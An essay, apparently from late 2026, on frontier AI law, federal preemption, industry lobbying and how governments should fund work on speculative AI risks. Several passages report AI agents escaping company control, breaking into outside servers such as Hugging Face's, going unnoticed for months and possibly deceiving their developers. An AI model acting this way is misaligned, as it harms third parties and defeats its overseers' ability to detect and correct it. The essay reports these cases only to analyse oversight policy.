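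A company can also change its framework. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training. The law requires a company that makes such a change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with something closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, and it is setting up an oversight office inside its financial regulator. The law takes effect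 on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's legislature had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups the Illinois bill with the California and New York laws as "closely related".

| Measure | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
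|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, frontier duties | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine since August |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
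| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also take on all the duties of the tiers below. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill in July 2026.

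| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
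| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a federally licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, and the licensed organisation would judge whether the framework itself was adequate. The accord requires only something like the first check from its auditors. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California does not do, making it harder for a company to adopt a weak one.

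The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is weaker. A developer would need to reduce risk only until a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. In the invented race between two firms, the careless firm's model carried an expected loss of $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion), so it would pass if its expected benefits were worth $30 billion. A better standard would also require any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. A firm that refused to spend $2 billion to avoid $15 billion in expected damage would then fail.

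The computing threshold may also become less suitable over time. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. If better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, as De Mooy expects, only Congress could bring those runs under the law.

The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power is the strongest part of the bill. After a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days. Continuing the suspension would require a final order of 90 days, supported by a written finding, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but it generally could not go to court until the final order.

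This would also restrain the government, because federal officials could use no other procedure to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that was why officials shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days, the bill would have required them to give written reasons. But they could have kept the models offline for more than twice as long before a court could intervene.

### Would these laws have helped in July 2026?

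OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face the week before. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control is a "critical safety incident", so the company would probably have had until 23 July to report it. California's narrower law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, which this one did not. The attack might still have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a much higher risk of catastrophe, but a company could dispute whether that condition was met.

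A reporting deadline does not help until a company knows what its agents have done. Anthropic took months to discover its earliest break-in, and the 72-hour deadline would have started running only when it had reason to believe a break-in had occurred. A reporting duty may even discourage a company from looking hard for incidents, which is a good reason to combine it with outside audits. The public might not learn more either, because incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential, with an anonymised summary sent to Congress once a year.

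The fines also look small beside the $1.7 billion that a careless firm gained on average in the invented race. California could fine the firm $1 million for a single violation. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rate of $1 million a day, a violation would have to last more than four and a half years before the fine matched the gain. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would match the gain for a company with a turnover of about $57 billion. A violation also brings bad publicity and may help victims who sue, but a company in a close race would probably fear an order to withdraw its model more than any of the American fines.

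### Ceiling or floor

Preemption is the power of a federal law to displace state laws. Congress can use it to set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. The technology industry has mostly wanted a ceiling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter ban in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With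 Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Two software trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, was among those who criticized its preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called displacing state laws a "generational mistake".

The two authors then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the act's preemption clause covers only three subjects (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting), but it has no expiry date, so it would last longer than the three-year ban. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was still attacking that ban in December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith reports.

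The July clause is also broader than the federal duties that would replace state law. It protects developers of any AI model from new state obligations on those three subjects, while the federal duties start at 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore could not require the developer of a smaller model to report on catastrophic risks, even though the federal law would impose no duties on that developer.

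Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so that "more protective" state laws would stand. If the federal deadline for incident reports stayed at 72 hours, it would presumably replace California's 15 days, while a state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its rule. A state law that allowed 15 days but covered many more developers would be harder to judge, because somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

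A federal floor is the better choice for safety while nobody knows which rules work, because states can try different ones and Congress can copy the best. It does little for companies that want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said on the panel Keith covered that the aim should be "a harmonized national approach". Congress could get close to that by making the floor strong enough that few states would see a need to add to it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued for roughly this on the same panel.

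### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is a weak mandate for frontier safety because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

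The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped then for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January have to start again. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides setting the floor, her new version would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

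Democrats can pass such a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the White House's March 2026 plan, which would displace state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI. Trahan's floor removes most of what the president and the industry hoped to get from a deal.

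A comprehensive federal law in 2027 therefore seems unlikely, and none of the three speakers on Keith's panel expected one within a year. A narrower law has a better chance. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If Congress does nothing, the states will probably keep passing their own laws. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill, which would make developers publish safety protocols and report incidents.

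### Callander's race

If Congress waits another two years, it will know more about AI, but the companies may also be more powerful. In *Regulating AI*, Stanford political economist Callander (2025) treats this as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's political power. Callander assumes that society learns about a technology's harms mainly by using it, so policymakers learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry more political power, and by the time policymakers know the right rule, the industry may be able to block it.

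In a simple version of the race, policymakers know enough to write a good rule when the industry reaches a size of 40, but the industry can block any rule it dislikes from a size of 30, so policymakers lose. Halving the industry's growth rate doesn't help, because it slows their learning equally. They win only if they can learn enough before the industry reaches 30, or if they can keep it from being powerful enough to block rules at that size.

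This is a good argument for thin disclosure laws such as SB 53. Incident reports and audits may prevent little harm directly, but they let legislators learn more from each generation of models. Companies are unlikely to volunteer this information. Callander cites his own work with Li, which finds that firms hoping to profit from a technology are hard to persuade to reveal what they know about its harms, and that more competition makes this harder.

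Callander proposes two ways to limit the industry's power. Congress could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. He thinks finance might look different if the US consumer finance regulator had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. Congress could also shape the industry so that the companies with the most money are not the ones with the most jobs and public sympathy. Rival firms would then reveal useful information as they lobbied against each other.

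The FRONTIER Act only partly follows the first remedy. It creates a new Under Secretary for AI security, but the Secretary of Commerce appoints that official and also holds the emergency power. Both would answer to the president, so a company with influence over the president could use it to influence the regulator.

Callander gives no equations or data in this paper and so can't estimate how long the race will last. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, accepts that delay leaves less opportunity to regulate, but thinks the deeper problem is ignorance rather than a lack of political will. In his view, even a legislature free of lobbying would not yet know what to require. That seems too pessimistic about incident reporting, where the first step is fairly obvious, but it accurately describes the debate over safety thresholds.

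### Is the industry winning?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes public rules to serve its own interests. AI companies certainly spend money on politics. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The sums for campaigns are much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In early 2026, Meta was planning to spend $65 million on state elections. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, puts the total for 2025 at "hundreds of millions of dollars". He campaigns against the industry's position, but the known sums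 make his figure believable.

However, AI companies don't all want the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. This split is close to the divided industry Callander hoped for, although Anthropic has interests of its own.

The industry's political spending has had mixed results. It lost the Senate vote on state laws, failed to stop Connecticut's AI law, and ended 2026 with a Congress more eager to regulate. Callander lists four sources of political power: the number of votes an industry can deliver, public sympathy, money, and how widely its supporters are spread. Frontier developers have plenty of money but employ few people, and most of the public thinks they are moving too fast. Their best public argument is probably the race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy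 the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing oversight that slows its AI companies.

The industry has done better when it needed to persuade only a few people. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act after heavy lobbying, though she may also have wanted to match California. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it but before any court ruled.

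Fiefia's first attempt in Utah ended similarly. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in their party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many factors affect a primary result, but voters evidently did not punish him for the bill.

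Capture can also produce too much regulation. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. Safety advocates and large AI companies could similarly support rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by placing its most expensive duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, whereas a costly licence for everyone would help the incumbents much more.

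The EU's retreat in 2026 is harder to classify. The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and most of them were due to start in August 2026. In July, the National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027, and had postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards they needed in order to comply were also late.

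The delay did not affect the frontier duties, which became enforceable six days after the amending law took effect. This is almost the reverse of what *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) would suggest, since Koonin considers rules on the use of AI broadly feasible but sees much deeper obstacles to rules on developing frontier models. One likely reason the frontier duties were not delayed is that they bind a handful of companies that already had safety frameworks, while the high-risk duties affect thousands of firms that had barely started preparing.

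### Do the laws make AI safer?

There is no good measurement yet of what binding AI laws add. California's SB 53 was in force throughout the break-ins of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the state. The break-ins show that disclosure was not enough to keep the companies' agents under control. They do not prove that the law failed, since it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

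Not every document that companies now publish is a result of the laws, since many developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. To test the laws' effect fairly, researchers would need to look for things that companies did only after a duty began, such as reporting incidents they would otherwise have hidden or delaying a model because an auditor objected. New York's later start may make this test a little easier, though a developer that sells in both states will probably adopt the stricter procedure everywhere.

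The first official figures should come from California, whose emergency services office must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incident reports in January 2027. They will be hard to interpret because a high count could mean that models are getting more dangerous or that companies are reporting honestly, and because California's definition might exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

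## How much should governments spend on risks that are still speculative?

Incident reports and audits help a government only if it employs people who can understand them. It has to hire those people before it knows how badly it will need them, because much of their work concerns speculative risks, which are possible harms with too little track record to estimate their probability. Insurers can price car insurance because many drivers crash every year, but there is no comparable record of how often AI systems help someone start a pandemic. A treasury still has to decide how much to spend without that data, since leaving the risk out of the budget means spending nothing on it.

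### Why governments spend too little in advance

Democratic governments are bad at paying for this kind of preparation. Many set budgets one year at a time. The US Congress votes on most agencies' money annually and is often late, so a testing centre that hires engineers this year can't be sure it will have the money to pay them next year. Elections make this worse, because a minister who funds prevention has to find the money now, while the disaster it prevents would probably have happened under a successor. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

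Spending rules that work well elsewhere are another obstacle. A British department normally has to show the Treasury that a programme's benefits will exceed its costs, and US agencies must plan how they will measure whether their programmes work. A road safety scheme can pass such a test with figures from similar roads, but no such figures exist for a programme against a new danger. Demands for proof are also easy to abuse. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for years by playing up gaps in the evidence that smoking caused disease. But if governments dropped the demand altogether, anyone with a frightening story could claim public money. They can partly avoid this problem by first funding research to produce the missing evidence, which usually costs much less than acting on it.

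A government with enough money to work on speculative risks may still lack the people. An engineer who could design a test for loss of control could also help to stop AI-generated fraud, and a manager with only one such engineer will usually assign them to fraud because it already has victims. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, point out that private pay for these specialists can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. They also think institutions are slow to take exponential growth seriously. For over a decade, for example, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, a rate that makes an industry about nine times larger in ten years.

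### What the public institutes have

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best funded of the public bodies that examine frontier models. Besides its budget of £66 million a year, it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power and can give outside researchers over £15 million in grants. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

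The European Commission's AI Office employed more than 125 people in 2025, but they included lawyers and economists, and many worked on promoting AI rather than on frontier safety. The office sits inside a larger Commission department, so its budget is hard to separate. The Commission can legally demand access to a model, while the British testers can only ask for it. But Winter and Bullock report that the EU struggles to fill its technical posts, and they want it to resist political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

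The American centre's $10 million a year is small compared with either of these, and tiny compared with what the developers spend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). At that rate, Alphabet would match the American centre's annual budget in less than half an hour and the British institute's in about four hours. Much of this money pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and finding out what a model can do costs far less than building it. But the public institutes have to hire from the same small pool of engineers as the developers.

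### How the US AI Safety Institute lost its name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also wanted the centre to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Wallsten describes the original institute as "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years. "Dismantled" is a slight overstatement, because the centre continued to test models. But the administration's examples of demonstrable risks did not include loss of control, and thirteen months later hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

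The centre's leadership has been even less stable than its name. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October, the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

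Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was happening, because the centre had stopped publishing its reports by August.

A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or change its purpose. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to vote the money separately, normally every year.

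### The sum, and what it leaves out

The usual argument for spending more begins with the size of the possible loss. Suppose a $100 million programme is meant to make a $10 trillion catastrophe less likely. It breaks even if it lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000 ($100 million divided by $10 trillion), for example from 2% to 1.999%.

This treats the loss as if it would happen today. Governments normally discount future losses, partly because money they invest now will grow and partly because they expect later generations to be richer. If the discount rate is r and the loss is t years away, the formula becomes:

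break-even reduction = cost × (1 + r)ᵗ ÷ loss

US agencies have traditionally used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 3%, a loss of $10 trillion in thirty years counts as about $4.1 trillion today, and at 7% as about $1.3 trillion. The table shows the break-even reduction in risk, in chances per 100,000.

| Years until the loss | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
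| 100 | 19 | 868 |

Discounting can determine the answer for a loss a century away. It matters much less for frontier AI, because most people who fear a catastrophe expect it within a few decades, and because even 7.6 in 100,000 is less than one in ten thousand. Many philosophers also object to discounting lives like money, and a government that agreed would get a figure closer to the one in the first row.

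The programme therefore looks like a bargain, but nobody can tell whether it achieves the reduction. To distinguish a 2% risk from a 1.999% risk with ordinary statistical confidence, researchers would have to observe about three billion worlds with the programme and three billion without it. An expert can guess, but few people have any feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the true reduction is 1 in 10 million, the programme returns one cent for every dollar.

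Rival programmes can make the same claim. A minister who accepts the calculation for one AI project has no obvious reason to reject it for the next, or for a project on volcanoes or engineered crop diseases. The claims can't all be true, because together the programmes can't remove more than the whole risk. If the risk of the AI catastrophe is 2%, removing it entirely is worth $200 billion before discounting, and at most 2,000 programmes can each remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of it. The minister can use this to set an upper limit on spending, but not to choose which programmes to fund.

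A programme might also do harm. If developers learned to pass an official test without making their models safer, the test could make everyone overconfident and raise the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. Winter and Bullock raise a related problem with arguments from tiny chances of an infinite loss. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the same reasoning could support developing it faster.

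The sum shows that spending to avert a small chance of catastrophe can be worthwhile, but to choose between programmes, a treasury needs results it can check within a few years. For a testing institute, these could include whether it found flaws the developer had missed, how quickly it found them and whether the developer fixed them. Britain's institute would do well on the first two. An institute that can't produce such results probably isn't reducing the risk of catastrophe, though producing them doesn't prove that it is.

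### The case for urgent harms first

Brookings' commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) argues that policymakers and researchers should devote most of their time and energy to more urgent harms, on the grounds that the dangerous systems are remote and public resources are limited. It still describes building systems as capable as people as extremely risky until somebody makes progress on the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of how to make a system pursue what its developers intend. It also supports continued research on the misbehaviour of today's models, since this may give clues about later ones.

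The argument therefore depends on timing. The commentary cites signs that progress had slowed and a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Its most important premise is about recursive self-improvement, which could quickly close the gap between today's models and dangerous ones. Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research "even at the level of a normal human technician", and concluded that there was still plenty of time.

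If a government has thirty years to prepare for dangerous AI systems, it can reasonably help today's fraud victims first. It would also spend its research money better later, when researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

### Can AI agents do AI research?

By autumn 2026, the premise looked weaker. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it added to its own software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

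These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies also benefit from looking advanced. There is less independent evidence, and it is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. So agents can now do much of a technician's work, contrary to what the commentary expected, but they still need a person to judge whether the result is good.

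There is also no sign yet that AI research has begun to accelerate itself. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI ability into one index, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which contradicts the claim of a slowdown. But a later Epoch analysis, from September 2026, put growth since September 2024 at a fairly steady 14 points a year. If AI systems were improving their successors in a self-sustaining loop, growth should have kept speeding up.

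The steady trend doesn't rule out an early stage of such a loop, because help from AI may be offsetting the growing difficulty of the research. But writing more code does not bring proportionally more progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

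A government can no longer count on plenty of time, though it has no proof that time is short. It can't safely wait for the acceleration to appear in Epoch's index, because it might then have only months to build an institute that takes years to staff.

Work on present harms also competes a little less with work on future ones than it used to. An engineer who works out how an AI agent broke into a real company's servers is both helping a present victim and studying loss of control. The commentary's case for prioritising urgent harms still makes sense where the work doesn't overlap, such as when a regulator must choose between investigating biased hiring software and modelling the motives of a superintelligence.

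### Buying information early

Winter and Bullock start from similar uncertainty but reach a very different conclusion about spending. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well if it has to. They assume a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that their military uses make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to build the institutions for it.

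They would spend the money mainly on information and people. Developers would report the results of safety tests to a federal agency. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without fear of being fired, even if their company had broken no law. Governments would pay for more model testing, write security standards to protect model weights from theft, and perhaps keep a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies.

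Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models the rules cover. Winter and Bullock illustrate this with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

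The case for buying information is more convincing than the break-even calculation because it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, in which case doing nothing would lead to $200 billion in damage. A strict rule would prevent that damage, but if the models were safe, it would cost the economy $50 billion in lost products. Without more information, either choice costs $40 billion on average.

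Suppose an institute tests the models and is right 90% of the time, whether they are safe or dangerous. If the government follows its advice, missed dangers cost $4 billion on average and false alarms another $4 billion. The institute saves $32 billion, enough to fund the American centre at its present budget for 3,200 years. These numbers are invented, but the institute would still be worth having if they were far smaller. It would be worthless if its tests were no better than a coin toss or if the government would do the same thing regardless of the results.

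Winter and Bullock want governments to be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the other 5% can justify its cost a thousand times over. That depends on how much the measure helps if it works. To return a thousand times its cost, a $100 million programme with a 5% chance of working against a $10 trillion loss would have to cut the probability of that loss by 20 percentage points if it worked. Hardly any programme could do that. To break even, it would have to cut the probability by only 0.02 points, which is much more plausible for a good testing institute.

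Hiring also limits how much governments can usefully spend, because an institute that can't fill its posts can't make good use of ten times the money. Raising the American centre's funding to the British level would cost roughly another $70 million a year. This seems easy to justify as a first step, and Congress could make later increases depend on what the centre finds.

The two authors also expect their measures to have a negligible effect on innovation. They discuss the objection that a government with a new tool will look for reasons to use it, and reply that elected politicians, in Congress and the White House in the case of the United States, can supervise the agencies. They published the essay in April 2026. That summer the government shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days, and by October the White House was drawing the testing centre closer to itself. White House supervision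 is a weak safeguard if the White House itself wants to use the tool. But keeping the government ignorant would not have prevented the shutdown, and officials who understood the models better might have found a narrower remedy.

Winter and Bullock saw at least part of this danger. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because they worried that a government could use control over advanced AI to entrench itself and punish its opponents. As an example, they cite the Department of War, which in their view appeared to be abusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Even with the bill's safeguards, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are closer to the kind of authority they were wary of.

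### Which risks are still speculative?

In January 2025, the first International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, distinguished harms that AI was already causing from dangers for which there was only partial evidence. The existing harms included scams and fake intimate images. The less certain dangers included AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

AI-assisted hacking is no longer a speculative risk. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A treasury can now estimate the cost of such hacking partly from past events.

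Loss of control is harder to classify. A catastrophe would happen only if an agent got out, people failed to notice in time, and they then couldn't stop it. Nuclear engineers break rare reactor accidents into similar steps and estimate the risk by multiplying the chance of each step given the ones before it. The incidents of 2026 provide some data on the first two steps, because agents got out at several companies and at least one break-in went unnoticed for months. They provide almost none on the third, because the companies apparently managed to stop the agents once they found them. Nobody can calculate the overall risk without an estimate for that third step. But better containment and faster detection reduce the overall risk whatever that estimate turns out to be, so a government can fund them before the full calculation is possible.

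Biological misuse remains more speculative. The cases in which Anthropic closed scientists' accounts show that people may try to use a model for dangerous research, but not that those scientists would have succeeded. There are no recorded cases of a runaway acceleration of AI research or of a system that people can't switch off.

Britain's 2026 Budget roughly follows this division. It provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security, of which about 70% goes to defences against hacking and biological threats. Of the money for biological threats, £65 million is for tracking dangerous infections and developing treatments. Such infections also arise naturally,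 so this money would be well spent even if no terrorist ever used AI. A government hardly needs to know how likely the speculative risk is before buying this kind of protection.

The funding for the new AI Biosecurity Lab is less reassuring. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million of public money. A lab that depends this heavily on the companies may find it awkward to report that their models are dangerous.

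Research on controlling systems more capable than people has fewer side benefits, and the break-even sum gives the least guidance here. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and a treasury could fund this research the same way. It could pay for a small permanent team now and agree in advance to expand it if, say, Epoch's index began to accelerate or independent researchers started to accept the agents' results. The conditions would have to be ones likely to occur early, because a few months' warning would not leave enough time to hire.

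## Should think tanks take on the long-term questions?

A government that funds a small permanent team to study distant risks still has to decide who should employ it. Think tanks have an obvious interest in being chosen, but there is a respectable four-step argument for choosing them.

- Research on long-term questions benefits the public.
- Companies have too little reason to do it.
- Governments lack the patience to do it.
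- Independent institutes can do it.

The long-term questions are mostly about how companies and countries will behave as AI improves, rather than what a particular model can do. Wallsten, who has drawn up a research agenda for a new institute, asks whether countries could enforce a limit on training without inspecting everything. They might be able to do so by checking cloud providers' records, the electricity that large training runs use, and the movement of chips through the supply chain. He also asks when rules make things worse, and which risks society has to address with better defences because no rule on developers can reduce them.

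Such work can be useful long after it is finished. The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013, when AI developers were hardly racing. Thirteen years later, more than a thousand employees of the leading developers described their position in much the same terms. The model gave people a clear way to state the problem, and no company could have made money by selling it. There is no sign that it slowed anyone down, however, and later models have contradicted some of its results.

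Companies do too little research on long-term questions because a developer that worked out how to verify an AI treaty, for example, would pay the whole cost while its rivals and everyone else shared the benefit. Economists call such research a public good. A company also has little reason to pay someone to find out whether its safety framework ever stops it from doing anything, since the answer might be unwelcome. Developers do publish thoughtful work on long-term policy, including Amodei's essays, but readers have to allow for the author's interest in the outcome. A 2023 TIME profile reported that Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, hoped to be free of such conflicts of interest, though she had also worked with AI companies on safety policy.

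The claim about governments is the weakest of the four, because the most famous long-range research programme on a dangerous technology got most of its money from government.

### What RAND did

In 1946, the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war. RAND became an independent nonprofit two years later. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. But the Air Force remained its only client through the 1950s, as Austin Long writes in a RAND study of its own deterrence research. The Air Force let the researchers choose most of their subjects and wanted them to emphasize long-term issues.

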